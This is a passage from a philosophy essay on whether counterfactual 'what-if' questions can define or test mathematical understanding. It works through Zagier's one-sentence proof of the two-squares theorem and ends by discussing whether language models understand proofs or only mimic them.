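The wiring in the boy's house might have been sound, but 13 could not have failed to be prime. Mărăşoiu (2019), in *Mathematical understanding and “What if things had been different?” questions*, turns this difference into an objection to Grimm. Its premises are:

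1. We understand something only if we know what it depends on.
2. We identify what it depends on by how we answer what-if questions.
3. In mathematics, things could not have been different.

People plainly do understand some mathematics, so if the premises leave them with no what-if questions to answer, Grimm's account is wrong about mathematics.

The step from the third premise to that conclusion needs explaining, since anybody can ask what would happen if 13 were not prime. The problem is that the standard theory of such conditionals, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed, makes every answer true. On this theory, "if A were true, B would be true" holds when B is true in the possible situations most like ours among those where A is true. If A is impossible, there are no such situations, and the conditional is true by default. For example, it is true that if 13 were not prime,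 26 would be a perfect square, and also true that 26 would not be a perfect square. An examiner who asked such a question would have to accept any answer, and so would learn nothing about which facts the student thinks depend on which others.

Grimm's paper offers the start of a reply. He contrasts someone who accepts that 207 + 86 = 293 because a calculator gives that answer with someone who sees that the sum could not be anything else. The second person, he says, grasps how things stand among the possibilities. That seems right, but every true sum is true in all possible situations, so all true sums stand in the same way among the possibilities. Knowing that this sum could not be otherwise doesn't help anyone say which other facts it depends on and which are irrelevant to it.

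Mărăşoiu considers and rejects three replies that Grimm might make. Other philosophers have found at least three ways to give what-if questions some content in mathematics. Each way allows something different to vary.

### Changing the object and leaving mathematics alone

Most what-if questions that mathematicians ask don't require supposing anything impossible. A theorem's hypotheses hold for some objects and fail for others, so one can pick an object for which a hypothesis fails. To ask what happens to McKay's proof with 4 in place of the prime p, one only has to consider the number 4. The ability Avigad describes, to say where a proof uses each hypothesis, requires only questions of this kind.

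Gijsbers (2017), in *A Quasi-Interventionist Theory of Mathematical Explanation*, builds a theory on this observation. He starts from Mark Steiner's proposal of 1978 that an explanatory proof lets us see how the theorem changes as we vary the object it is about. Steiner compared two proofs that

$$1+2+\dots+n = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}.$$

One proof that the whole numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2 uses induction. The formula is right for n = 1, and if it is right for n = k, then adding k + 1 gives k(k + 1)/2 + (k + 1) = (k + 1)(k + 2)/2, so it is right for n = k + 1 too. The other proof writes the sum forwards and then backwards on the line below. Each number and the one below it add up to n + 1, and there are n such pairs, so twice the sum is n(n + 1).

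If the series is changed to the odd numbers, 1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2n − 1), a reader who has grasped the pairing can find the new sum at once, because each pair adds up to 2n, there are n pairs, and half of 2n² is n². The inductive proof can confirm the formula n² once somebody has suggested it, but it doesn't show how to find it. The reader who understands the pairing should also see where it stops working. In 1 + 4 + 9, the outer terms add up to 10 but the middle term paired with itself adds up to 8, so the method doesn't apply.

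Gijsbers says that a proof recipe explains the theorem, and that the written proof is one application of this recipe. In his version of Woodward's scheme, we choose a domain of objects and a recipe for proving the value of one variable from the value of another. Here the domain is the series with constant pairs, the first variable is the sum of each pair, C, and the second is the total, nC/2. Gijsbers notes that we can't change the symmetry of 1 + 2 + … + n, but we can choose another series. He adds that if someone claimed to understand the recipe but had no idea how to sum the odd numbers, we would conclude that he hadn't understood it.

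This is the least mysterious reply, and it fits what teachers do. A follower of Mărăşoiu could still object that it changes the subject. Grimm's boy considers what would have happened to his own house, not what happened to a different house with better wiring. Similarly, that the first n odd numbers add up to n² is a fact about the odd numbers, and it isn't obvious that it reveals what the original sum depends on. The reply also requires someone to choose the domain. Gijsbers criticizes Steiner for leaving the relevant family of objects vague, but his own theory doesn't say whether to compare 13 with the other primes, the other odd numbers or all whole numbers, and each comparison brings out something different.

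### Supposing that mathematics were different

A bolder reply is to accept the impossible question and look for a sensible way to answer it. Lewis coined the word "countermathematical" for a conditional that supposes a mathematical falsehood, such as "if 13 were not prime, …". Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2017), in *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference*, argue that we can treat these conditionals like any others. We hold some facts fixed, change the fact in question (they say "twiddle"), and follow the effects through everything we leave free.

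The usual objection to asking what would happen if a mathematical truth were false is that a single false sum seems to undermine all of arithmetic. If 5 + 7 were 13, then 12 would be 13, since 5 + 7 is 12. Subtracting 12 from both sides would make 0 equal to 1, and multiplying both sides by any number would then make that number 0. Baron and colleagues reply that this argument holds too much fixed. When John wore a green jacket and we ask what would have happened if he had worn a blue one, we drop the fact that he wore the green one, so we don't conclude that the blue jacket would have been green. In the same way, someone who supposes that 5 + 7 is 13 should stop assuming that it is 12.

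Baron and colleagues also answer the worry that a composite 17 would not be 17 at all, and that we are only imagining a different use of the word "seventeen". They reply that a composite 17 would still come between 16 and 18. They add that we can ask what would follow if the Riemann hypothesis were true and what would follow if it were false, although one of these suppositions is impossible. When they wrote this in 2017, nobody knew which. It would be odd to say that number theorists who asked what would follow if it were false were really asking about the meaning of words.

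Baron and colleagues' main example is the 13-year cycle on which some North American cicadas emerge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* calls it perhaps the most discussed case of mathematics explaining a physical fact. A cicada with a 14-year cycle could coincide regularly with predators that have cycles of 1, 2, 7 or 14 years, but a 13-year cicada avoids all except those with cycles of 1 or 13. To work out whether the cicadas would have had a 13-year cycle if 13 had not been prime, Baron and colleagues replace multiplication with a new operation, multiplication*, which works as usual except that 2 times 6 is 13. A 13-year cicada would then coincide regularly with predators that have 2-year and 6-year cycles, so evolution would not have favoured a 13-year cycle.

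In *Counter Countermathematical Explanations*, Kasirzadeh (2021) argues that we cannot change just one product in this way. Suppose multiplication* makes 2 × 6 equal 13 and leaves every other product alone. Then 2 × 2 × 3 is 13 if we compute it as 2 × (2 × 3) = 2 × 6, but 12 if we compute it as (2 × 2) × 3 = 4 × 3.

Kasirzadeh's calculation leaves out the brackets. Baron and colleagues could avoid the contradiction by saying that 2 × (2 × 3) is 13 and (2 × 2) × 3 is 12, so that the grouping of factors matters. The new operation is consistent, but it is a poor replacement for multiplication, because unique factorization into primes depends on being able to regroup factors, and doubling 3 + 3 no longer gives the same result as doubling each 3 and adding. Her broader complaint therefore stands, that what they describe as a surgical strike on 13 becomes a "doomsday attack on number theory".

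Tump (2021) argues in *Mathematical counterfactuals with number-theoretic antecedents and extra-mathematical explanation* that the approach changes the structure of the numbers, and that the conditional is therefore no longer about the natural numbers.

*A Counterfactual Approach to Explanation in Mathematics* (Baron, Colyvan and Ripley, 2020) extends the method to explanations of one mathematical fact by another. Kasirzadeh discusses its treatment of the theorem that the product of three consecutive numbers is always divisible by 6. The theorem holds because at least one of the three numbers is even and exactly one is a multiple of 3. If none of 503, 504 and 505 were even, their product would be odd, since a product is even only if one of its factors is, and so 6 would not divide it.

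Kasirzadeh points out that 504 is 2 × 252, so we again have to change multiplication or deny that a multiple of 2 is even. She also finds the result too immediate to be informative, because the conclusion that the product isn't even follows almost directly from the supposition that no factor is.

Kasirzadeh's remaining objection is that there are many ways for 13 not to be prime, and whether the cicadas would still have a 13-year cycle depends on which one we pick. The number might gain the factors 2 and 6, or it might lose itself as a factor and have only the factor 1. The second way seems to involve fewer changes, and a 13-year cicada would then face even fewer predators. She suspects that Baron and colleagues picked the way that gives the answer they already expected. She thinks her criticisms also apply, with little modification, to similar proposals by other philosophers, including Alexander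 Reutlinger and his co-authors.

Baron and colleagues could say, as they do about the jacket, that every conditional of this sort requires us to decide what to hold fixed. We nearly always make the same decision about jackets without thinking, but even specialists disagree about what to hold fixed when the question is about 13. A countermathematical therefore has a definite answer only if whoever asks it also says which rules of arithmetic still apply.

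### Changing what the reasoner knows

Someone who doesn't know whether 4373 is prime can consider it possible that it isn't, even though that is mathematically impossible. In *Mathematical Explanations*, Halpern (2024) uses possibilities of this kind to explain why 4373 is a sum of two squares.

He adapts a definition of causal explanation that he had developed with Judea Pearl. A causal model consists of variables and equations that say how some of them determine others. A setting is a model together with the values of whatever lies outside it. The reasoner's state of knowledge is the set K of settings that she can't rule out. Relative to K, a fact or combination of facts E explains an outcome F if it meets these conditions, whose labels are Halpern's:

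- **EX1(a)** In every setting in K where E and F both hold, some part of E is a cause of F or belongs to one.
- **EX1(b)** In every setting in K, making E true makes F true.
- **EX2** No smaller part of E meets both of the conditions above.
- **EX3** E and F hold together in at least one setting in K.
- **EX4** In at least one setting in K, F holds without E, so that someone who learns F doesn't thereby already know E. (Without this, the explanation is trivial.)

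In the simplest case, a cause is something without which the outcome would not have happened. If the outcome would change only if several facts changed together, the cause is the whole combination.

Normally this definition is useless for mathematics. Every possible setting obeys the laws of arithmetic, so the reasoner already counts as knowing that 4373 is prime and can't learn anything from that fact. Halpern therefore lets K contain settings in which 4373 is not prime.

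His reasoner knows Fermat's two-squares theorem, that an odd prime is a sum of two squares if and only if it leaves remainder 1 on division by 4. She also knows that 4373 leaves remainder 1, since it is 4 × 1093 + 1. She doesn't know whether it is prime, or what would follow if it weren't. Halpern represents the second uncertainty with two models. In one, a composite 4373 would not be a sum of two squares. In the other, it would be. That makes four settings:

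| Setting | If 4373 were composite, it would be | Is it prime? | Is it a sum of two squares? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | not a sum of two squares | yes | yes |
| B | not a sum of two squares | no | no |
| C | a sum of two squares | yes | yes |
| D | a sum of two squares | no | yes |

The proposed explanation is that 4373 is prime and leaves remainder 1. Both facts and the outcome hold in settings A and C. If we changed the remainder in either setting but kept the number prime, Fermat's theorem would imply that it was not a sum of two squares. The remainder is therefore a cause in both, as EX1(a) requires. EX1(b) holds because making 4373 prime with remainder 1 guarantees the outcome in all four settings.

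EX2 holds because neither the remainder nor primality is enough alone. The remainder alone fails EX1(b), since in setting B, 4373 leaves remainder 1 but isn't a sum of two squares. Primality alone fails EX1(a), since in setting C the number would have been a sum of two squares anyway. Settings A and C satisfy EX3. Setting D satisfies EX4, because the number is a sum of two squares there without being prime.

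The reasoner's doubt about composite numbers is sensible, because a composite number that leaves remainder 1 on division by 4 may or may not be a sum of two squares. Two such numbers close to 4373 are 4369, which is 17 × 257 and equals 65² + 12², and 4377, which is 3 × 1459 and is not a sum of two squares. (If 3 divides a² + b², it divides both a and b, so 9 divides a² + b². But 9 does not divide 4377.) Settings B and D are impossible for 4373, but they describe things that are true of other numbers. In this example, Halpern's reply is therefore closer to changing the object than it looks.

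A more direct answer to the original question is that 4373 = 62² + 23². Halpern argues that this is at best a partial explanation, because if 4373 is a prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, then in the model it would be a sum of two squares even if this equation were false.

The verdict is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the definition as Halpern states it. EX1(a) allows an explanation to be only part of a cause. He relies on this in his example of a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match would have started. When both occur, neither is a cause alone, but he still counts each as an explanation because the two together are a cause. The equation and the remainder work the same way. Suppose 4373 is prime. If we make the equation false and also change the remainder, the number is no longer a sum of two squares, so the two facts together are a cause and the equation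 is part of it. Similar combinations exist in the other settings, and the equation meets every condition. Halpern could tighten EX1(a) to get the result he wants, but then lightning would no longer explain the fire.

He also has an argument from probability, which this problem doesn't affect. Before calculating, a reasoner should think it more likely that 4373 is prime than that it equals 62² + 23². About a quarter of the odd numbers of that size are prime, whereas the chance that a given number equals the sum of two particular squares is tiny. Other things being equal, an explanation that was more likely beforehand is a better one.

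Kasirzadeh objects to accounts that rely on what a person considers possible. If the truth of a countermathematical varies from one person to another, she argues, it can't establish what really explains what. That is a reasonable objection to a theory of explanation, but less so to a theory of understanding, because one person can understand something that another doesn't.

A different problem arises when the reasoner learns more. Once she has checked that 4373 is prime, she can rule out settings B and D. Primality is then no longer needed to guarantee the outcome, so the explanation includes only the remainder, which she already knew, and is trivial by EX4. Yet she understands the fact better than before. Halpern's definition is better suited to describing the information a learner lacks than what an expert has. It also doesn't explain Fermat's theorem itself, which the reasoner simply knows.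 Understanding why all these primes are sums of two squares requires a proof.

### Two proofs of one identity

In *Challenges Facing Counterfactual Accounts of Explanation in Mathematics*, Lange (2021) grants that countermathematicals have sensible answers but thinks those answers don't amount to explanation. He argues that counterfactual accounts make explanatory power too easy to achieve and fail to capture its direction or why some proofs explain and others don't. Avigad's two proofs that the product of two sums of two squares is itself a sum of two squares are a good test of these challenges.

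The algebraic proof just multiplies out both sides of an identity. The other depends on the rule that the norm of a product is the product of the norms, which holds for Gaussian integers (the complex numbers a + bi with a and b integers) because of a symmetry. The number −1 has two square roots, i and −i, which behave identically in arithmetic. If we swap them throughout a correct calculation, it stays correct. Write ᾱ for the number we get from α by this swap, so that a + bi becomes a − bi. Swapping in a product is then the same as swapping in each factor. The norm N(α) is α times ᾱ, which comes to a² + b², and so

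$$N(\alpha\beta) = \alpha\beta\cdot\bar\alpha\bar\beta = \alpha\bar\alpha\cdot\beta\bar\beta = N(\alpha)N(\beta).$$

The Gaussian integers 2 + i and 3 + 2i have norms 5 and 13. Their product is 4 + 7i, which gives 65 = 4² + 7². Replacing 3 + 2i with its conjugate, 3 − 2i, leaves the norm at 13, and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i gives 65 = 8² + 1². Diophantus noticed both ways of writing 65, and both come from multiplying a number of norm 5 by a number of norm 13.

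Avigad finds that the algebraic proof leaves the result mysterious. But the proof does show that the result depends on the cancellation of −2abcd and +2abcd. If those terms hadn't cancelled, the identity would have failed. A counterfactual account therefore seems to have to count the proof as an explanation. One could make a similar remark about some step in almost any proof, so the account does appear to make explanation too easy.

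Sam Baron had already proposed a stricter condition the year before. Baron (2020), in *Counterfactual Scheming*, holds that a counterfactual explains only when it is an instance of a general scheme. This would exclude one-off remarks about particular steps, but perhaps not this one. The same cancellation occurs if we replace a² + b² with a² + nb² for any whole number n, since

$$(a^2+nb^2)(c^2+nd^2) = (ac-nbd)^2+n(ad+bc)^2.$$

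Someone can verify this whole family of identities by multiplying out and remain just as puzzled about where they come from.

The direction of explanation is even harder to capture. The equation N(α)N(β) = N(αβ), written out in terms of a, b, c and d, is the identity about sums of squares. If either one failed, the other would too, so the dependence runs equally in both directions. But it is natural to say that the norm explains the identity and strange to say the reverse. With physical causes, interventions can often settle the direction, as they do with the barometer, but nobody can intervene on a norm. Halpern's models have a direction only because he writes the equations so that primality and the remainder determine whether 4373 is a sum of two squares.

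Gijsbers accepts that the direction doesn't come from mathematics itself. He develops a substitute for interventions that makes the direction subjective, and argues that some causal explanations are subjective in the same way. In *The Narrow Counterfactual Account of Distinctively Mathematical Explanation*, Povich aims to recover the direction by taking the facts to be explained in a special, narrow sense, but his proposal concerns explanations of physical facts, not of theorems.

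Picking out explanatory proofs is difficult because both proofs have the same conclusion. What that conclusion depends on is the same however it is proved, so facts about dependence can't by themselves favour one proof. But the proofs can differ in how much a reader is able to work out afterwards. For example, 3 = 1² + 1² + 1² and 5 = 2² + 1² + 0² are sums of three squares, but their product, 15, is not. The product of two sums of four squares, however, is always a sum of four squares. A reader of the algebraic proof could only guess at identities and multiply them out. A reader of the Gaussian proof would know to look for a number system whose norm is a sum of three or four squares. The quaternions are a suitable system for four squares, and none exists for three.

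This goes some way towards meeting Lange's challenge, provided we count the kinds of question a proof helps with, not just how many. Lange argues that giving more information about dependence can even make a proof less explanatory. We could add to the Gaussian proof a table of 10,000 expressions like a² + 7b² and a³ + b³, noting whether each has a product rule. Readers could then answer far more what-if questions, but the longer text would explain the original theorem no better, and most readers would probably find the idea harder to spot.

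### A definition or a test

These objections affect two claims differently. The first is that what-if answers define explanation, so that understanding something consists of having those answers. The second is that asking what-if questions is a good way to find out whether someone understands. The second could be true even if the first is false.

Mărăşoiu's objection is to the definition. It would also undermine the test only if mathematical what-if questions had no right or wrong answers, and many have them. For example, a student asked for the sum of the first n odd numbers has to say n², whether or not the question counts as supposing that things had been different. The complaint that such questions change the subject is also about the definition, since a test can reasonably ask about one thing to find out whether someone understands another, as Hills's question about fish does.

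Kasirzadeh and Tump also criticize a theory of explanation, but their arguments apply to one kind of test too. An examiner who asks what would be true if 13 were not prime can't fairly mark the answers unless she says what stays fixed. She could instead ask which steps of a proof would no longer be justified if we didn't know that 13 was prime. That question has a definite answer and requires no alternative arithmetic. Kasirzadeh's complaint about relying on what a person considers possible applies to the definition but not to a test, which is supposed to be about a particular person.

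Lange's points about direction and about picking out explanatory proofs also don't affect the test, but his point that explanation comes too easily does. A correct answer to a what-if question is weak evidence of understanding if routine calculation can produce it. Someone who is asked whether the product rule still holds for a² + 2b² might look up the general identity, put in n = 2 and multiply out, without knowing why it works. Asking about three squares is better because there is no identity to check, although someone who remembered that 15 is not a sum of three squares could also answer correctly.

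## One short proof and the questions that test understanding of it

Fermat's two-squares theorem has many proofs. *A One-Sentence Proof* (Zagier, 1990) proves the hard half, that every prime p = 4k + 1 is a sum of two squares, in a single sentence. The proof suits what-if questions because it needs only school algebra and anyone can work through it by hand with a small number. Most readers also find it much easier to check than to understand.

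The one technical idea is an involution, a map from a set to itself that brings every element back to where it started when applied twice. One example is changing the sign of a whole number. A fixed point is an element that the map doesn't move, such as 0 in this example. An involution pairs up the elements it moves, so on a finite set it moves an even number of them. The size of the set and the number of fixed points are therefore either both odd or both even.

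Let S be the set of triples (x, y, z) of positive whole numbers with x² + 4yz = p. Zagier's map replaces each triple in S with a new one, by a rule that depends on how x compares with y − z and 2y:

| Case | When it applies | New first entry | New second entry | New third entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | x is less than y − z | x + 2z | z | y − x − z |
| Middle | x is between y − z and 2y | 2y − x | y | x − y + z |
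| Third | x is greater than 2y | x − 2y | x − y + z | y |

He asserts that it is an involution with exactly one fixed point, so S has an odd number of elements. Every involution on S therefore has a fixed point, including the swap that sends (x, y, z) to (x, z, y). A fixed point of the swap has y = z, so p = x² + 4y² = x² + (2y)².

For p = 13 there are three triples: (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). The middle case applies to (1, 1, 3) and leaves it unchanged. The first case sends (1, 3, 1) to (3, 1, 1), and the third case sends it back. The swap exchanges (1, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 1) but fixes (3, 1, 1), so 13 = 3² + 4·1·1 = 3² + 2².

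Zagier left several checks to the reader. S is finite because no entry can exceed p. The new triple always satisfies the same equation. In the middle case, for example, (2y − x)² + 4y(x − y + z) multiplies out to x² + 4yz. Elsholtz, in *A combinatorial approach to sums of two squares and related problems*, checks the rest. The first case sends triples to the third, the third sends them back, and the middle case sends triples to itself. No triple falls between the cases, because x = 2y would make p even and x = y − z would make p the square (y + z)². A fixed point therefore lies in the middle case and has x = y. Then p = x(x + 4z), and since p is prime, x is 1 and z is k.

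The proof shows that 4373, the prime in Halpern's example, is a sum of two squares, but it doesn't identify the squares. Elsholtz compares the method with McKay's proof of Cauchy's theorem, which also works by choosing a clever set and sorting its members into small families.

### Where the map comes from

A reader can confirm all of this and still have no idea how anybody thought of it. The blog post *Happy St Patricks Day and Sum of Squares* (2009) notes that the proof clearly works when you read it carefully, but "if you look away it seems magical".

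The choice of S is the easier part to explain. Elsholtz reports a derivation by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who began with the goal, p = x² + 4y², and replaced one of the two y's with a new variable z. The goal is then to find a solution of x² + 4yz = p in which y = z. The equation is symmetric in y and z, so swapping them is an involution, and its fixed points are the solutions wanted. There must be at least one if S has an odd number of elements, and a second involution with exactly one fixed point would prove that it does.

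For the second involution there is a picture, which Chan (2021), in *Windmills of the Minds*, credits to Alexander Spivak. A triple (x, y, z) describes a windmill made of a central square of side x and four rectangular arms. Each arm has a side of length y lying along the square and sticks out by z, so the total area is x² + 4yz. These are the three windmills for 13, with the central square marked # and the arms lettered:

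```
  (1,3,1)         (3,1,1)           (1,1,3)

                                  . . . a . . .
 . a . . .       . a . . .        . . . a . . .
 . a b b b       . # # # b        . . . a . . .
 . a # c .       . # # # .        d d d # b b b
 d d d c .       d # # # .        . . . c . . .
 . . . c .       . . . c .        . . . c . . .
                                  . . . c . . .
```

The first two windmills have the same outline. Dubach and Mühlböck (2021), in *Formal Verification of Zagier's One-Sentence Proof*, explain that any such outline contains one or two windmills, counting mirror images as the same. Zagier's map sends each windmill to the other one with its outline, or to itself if there is no other. The picture makes it obvious that doing this twice changes nothing. A windmill is the only one with its outline when its arms are exactly as wide as the square, which makes it a cross,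 like the third one above. The three formulas are just rules for finding a windmill's partner. The geometry has five cases, but three of them lead to the same formula.

Elsholtz derives the same map algebraically, by looking for a rule that computes the new entries from x, y and z with fixed whole-number coefficients, leaves x² + 4yz unchanged, and fixes the obvious triple (1, 1, k) for every k. Comparing coefficients leaves only two candidates, the rule that changes nothing and Zagier's middle formula. The middle formula produces negative entries when x > 2y or x < y − z, so Elsholtz gets separate formulas for those triples by combining it with the swap and a change of sign.

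Either explanation would let a reader motivate the proof, which is one of the abilities on Avigad's list. Neither is needed to verify it.

### Changing the number

What happens if we run the proof on a number n that is not a prime of the form 4k + 1?

The first case is n = 7. A square leaves remainder 0 or 1 on division by 4, and so does x² + 4yz. Since 7 leaves remainder 3, no triple (x, y, z) satisfies x² + 4yz = 7. Zagier's map therefore has no fixed points, and the proof cannot continue. The same fact about remainders shows that 7 isn't a sum of two squares.

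The number 21 has the form 4k + 1, but it is 3 × 7. Its four triples are (1, 1, 5), (1, 5, 1), (3, 1, 3) and (3, 3, 1). Zagier's map is still an involution, but now it fixes both (1, 1, 5) and (3, 3, 1). Since S has an even number of elements, the swap need not have a fixed point. It has none, so 21 is not a sum of two squares.

The proof breaks down at the same place for n = 65. Zagier's map fixes both (1, 1, 16) and (5, 5, 2), and S has 16 elements. Because 16 is even, the argument doesn't show that the swap has a fixed point, although 65 is a sum of two squares, 1² + 8².

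With n = 45, the map has three fixed points, (1, 1, 11), (3, 3, 3) and (5, 5, 1), and S has seven elements. Three fixed points work as well as one because the argument only needs an odd number. The swap must therefore also have a fixed point. It is (3, 3, 3), which gives 45 = 3² + 6².

There is a general rule behind these counts. Suppose n = 4k + 1 is not a square. The fixed points of Zagier's map are the triples with x = y, so each one gives a factorization n = x(x + 4z) with the smaller factor first. Conversely, take any factorization n = de with d < e. Both factors are odd, and their product leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, so they leave the same remainder as each other, either both 1 or both 3. Their difference is then a multiple of 4, and (d, d, (e − d)/4) is a fixed point. Since each factorization uses up two divisors,

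$$\text{number of fixed points}=\tfrac12\times(\text{number of divisors of } n).$$

A prime has two divisors, so it has one fixed point. The number 45 has six divisors (1, 3, 5, 9, 15 and 45), so it has three fixed points.

From the rule we can also work out exactly which n the proof covers. Half the number of divisors is odd only when n is a prime q raised to one of the powers 1, 5, 9, …, times a square that q doesn't divide. In that case q must have the form 4k + 1, and n is q times a square, so we can write q as a sum of two squares and scale up. For example, multiplying 5 = 1² + 2² by 9 gives 45 = 3² + 6². Dropping the hypothesis that n is prime therefore extends the proof to more numbers, but only to ones that follow easily from the original theorem.

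For n = 9, a different step fails, because the map isn't defined on the whole of S. The triples are (1, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 1), and the second has x = 1 = y − z, so none of the three cases applies to it. Chan counts 0 as a natural number, which causes a different problem. The triple (3, y, 0) then belongs to S for every y, so S is infinite. Which step fails for 9 therefore depends on whether 0 counts as a natural number. Whether 9 is a sum of two squares depends on the same convention, since the only way to write it as one is 3² + 0².

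| n | Triples | Fixed by Zagier's map | Fixed by the swap | Does the proof work? | Sum of two squares? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 3 | 1 | 1 | yes | 3² + 2² |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| 21 | 4 | 2 | 0 | no | no |
| 65 | 16 | 2 | 2 | no | 1² + 8², 7² + 4² |
| 45 | 7 | 3 | 1 | yes, with "one" changed to "an odd number" | 3² + 6² |
| 9 | 2 | map undefined at (1, 2, 1) | 0 | no | only with 0² |

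Elsholtz starts from (1, 1, k), applies the swap and Zagier's map in turn, and shows that this walk must arrive at another fixed point of one of the two maps. For a prime, Zagier's map has no other fixed point, so the walk must end at a fixed point of the swap. If Zagier's map had two fixed points, the walk could end at the second one, and the swap might have none. For 13, the walk goes from (1, 1, 3) to (1, 3, 1) to (3, 1, 1). This turns the proof into a slow method for finding the squares.

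For 21, the walk goes from (1, 1, 5) through (1, 5, 1) and (3, 1, 3) to (3, 3, 1), the second fixed point of Zagier's map, which encodes 3 × 7. For 65, it goes from (1, 1, 16) to (1, 4, 4) in eight moves and gives 1² + 8². A second walk, from (5, 5, 2) to (7, 2, 2), gives 7² + 4². So two fixed points of Zagier's map may lead to each other or each to a pair of squares, and counting alone can't distinguish the two cases. Shiu (1996) noted in *Involutions associated with sums of two squares* that the same process can factorize suitable composite numbers.

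### Four ways of answering

We could put these questions to four answerers. The first has memorized the proof word for word, and the second checks each step. The third is a calculator that tests any n by brute force. The fourth can say which step fails and why.

The reciter can say nothing about 21 unless the text happens to mention it. Zagier does comment in his note that, of the claims he leaves to the reader, only the one about exactly one fixed point requires p to be a prime of the form 4k + 1. This is correct, and somebody who had memorized it could give good-sounding answers about 21 and 65. But the other claims still need a condition on p, though a weaker one than primality, and "the number of fixed points" would be the wrong answer for 9.

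Dubach and Mühlböck's work gives a good idea of what the second answerer is like. They wrote Zagier's proof in Coq, a proof checker like Lean. To confirm that the map undoes itself, Coq works through the nine ways of applying its three cases twice, and for each it either proves that the original triple comes back or derives a contradiction. This check doesn't use the windmills. If 45 replaced p, a checker of this kind would correctly reject the claim that there is exactly one fixed point, because there are three. It would also reject 21 at the same line. Only someone who knows what the line is for can see that the argument for 45 needs a change of one word and that the argument for 21 can't be repaired.

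The calculator subtracts one square after another from n and checks whether the remainder is also a square, a method Chan mentions. Its output is "no" for 7 and 21, which are not sums of two squares, and "yes" for 45 and 65, which are. It answers every question about the theorem correctly without containing any information about Zagier's proof.

Questions about a theorem are therefore different from questions about its proof. The proof fails in the same way for 21 and 65, but only 65 is a sum of two squares. 45 is also a sum of two squares, and the proof does work for it. Elsholtz states at the outset that a positive whole number is a sum of two squares exactly when each prime of the form 4k + 3 divides it an even number of times. A person who knew this fact could answer every question about the theorem without having heard of Zagier. The fourth answerer may not know whether 65 is a sum of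 two squares, and can correctly reply that this proof doesn't settle the question. Answering "no, because 65 isn't prime" would be worse than not knowing, because it confuses the failure of a proof with the falsity of its conclusion.

Asking how many fixed points there are is a weak test, because the calculator could be programmed to list the triples and would then report two for 65 and three for 45 without any grasp of the argument. A better question asks for a reason, or for a prediction that would be tedious to reach by listing. The fourth answerer, told that 1,000,001 is 101 × 9901 and that both factors are prime, can say at once that the fixed points are (1, 1, 250000) and (101, 101, 2450), and that the proof therefore won't settle this case.

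One can also change a step and keep the same number. Suppose the third case applied when x ≥ 2y instead of x > 2y. A triple with x = 2y would then get a first entry of 0, which S doesn't allow. The proof still works, because no odd number has such a triple.

Repairing the proof is harder. For n = 25, the three cases miss two of the seven triples, (1, 3, 2) and (3, 4, 1). Extending the map to send each of these to itself makes it an involution on all of S. Together with (1, 1, 6), this gives three fixed points. Since three is odd, the swap must also have a fixed point. It is (3, 2, 2), which gives 25 = 3² + 4². For n = 9, the same repair gives two fixed points, an even number, so the argument doesn't show that the swap has one.

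The hardest questions require the reader to prove a new theorem. Dubach and Mühlböck also checked a proof, first published by Terence Jackson, that every prime that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 8 has the form a² + 2b². It begins with triples satisfying x² + 2yz = p. For p = 11 these are (1, 1, 5), (1, 5, 1) and (3, 1, 1), and the last gives 11 = 3² + 2·1². A reader who has followed Dijkstra's reasoning could guess this starting point, since it comes from splitting a variable in the goal, as before. The second involution is harder to guess, because it has five cases and Dubach and Mühlböck know of no picture for it. When Elsholtz tried the same approach on primes of the form 24k + 5, using 3x² + 2yz, he needed infinitely many cases and they still left a gap. So failing to find Jackson's map isn't evidence that someone has misunderstood Zagier's.

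### Tracking the steps of the proof

Some AI researchers think a system understands something if it has a "world model" of it, meaning internal representations that track objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) uses Zagier's proof as one of three examples against this idea. The paper argues that understanding doesn't consist in having a world model, not that AI systems can't understand anything.

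A world model applied to a proof would treat what has been established so far as a state and each inference as a transition to the next state. Gupta and Pruthi argue that tracking such states amounts to verification, which Poincaré contrasted with understanding. They claim that tracking supplies none of three abilities on Avigad's list. It is enough to confirm that Zagier's map has exactly one fixed point, but not to explain why that step is crucial and the check that the map is an involution is routine. Nor is it enough to explain why S was a natural set to choose, or to give the overall strategy, which is to count one set using two involutions.

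This argument is convincing for a tracker that only follows the proof for one prime. But people usually expect a world model to predict what happens when conditions change. If the tracker could rerun the proof for 21, 45 and 65, the results would show that S stays finite, the map stays an involution, and only the number of fixed points varies. That would be a good reason to single out the fixed-point step. But rerunning the proof would not supply Dijkstra's reason for choosing S, so the other half of the argument still holds.

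Gupta and Pruthi consider the reply that a system's states could represent the ideas behind the proof as well as its lines, for example that the aim is to show S has an odd number of elements, or that extra fixed points are extra factorizations. They answer that if states can contain anything, a defender can respond to every failure by adding another state, and nothing could refute the view. They also call the reply circular, because it says that world models capture understanding "if we put understanding into the states".

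The first complaint applies to someone who adds states after each failure, but a proposal made in advance can be shown to be wrong. If a system represents the fixed points as factorizations of n, it should expect three for 45 and two for 65 before it lists any triples. If it expects one in both cases, or can find the number only by listing triples, the proposal is false. The charge of circularity is harder to answer, because once the states include the reason for choosing S and the purpose of counting the fixed points, those ideas explain the understanding, and the notion of tracking states adds very little.

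## Mimicry, and the arguments that a language model can do nothing else

Gupta and Pruthi reject one account of understanding, but they don't deny that an AI system could understand a proof. Other writers deny it and think a language model can only mimic proofs, which means producing the text by a process that doesn't depend on why the proof works. There are several ways to mimic a proof, and some produce correct proofs much more often than others.

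### Four ways to mimic a proof

The usual proof that √2 is irrational is a good example. Suppose √2 = a/b, with the fraction in lowest terms. Then a² = 2b², so 2 divides a², and therefore 2 divides a. Write a = 2c. Then b² = 2c², so 2 divides b as well, which contradicts the assumption that the fraction was in lowest terms.

A mimic can recite a proof from memory, which always gives a correct result but doesn't help with any other theorem. Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, report that early language models were rather like this. They consistently proved that √2 is irrational but often failed when asked about √3, √8 or √23.

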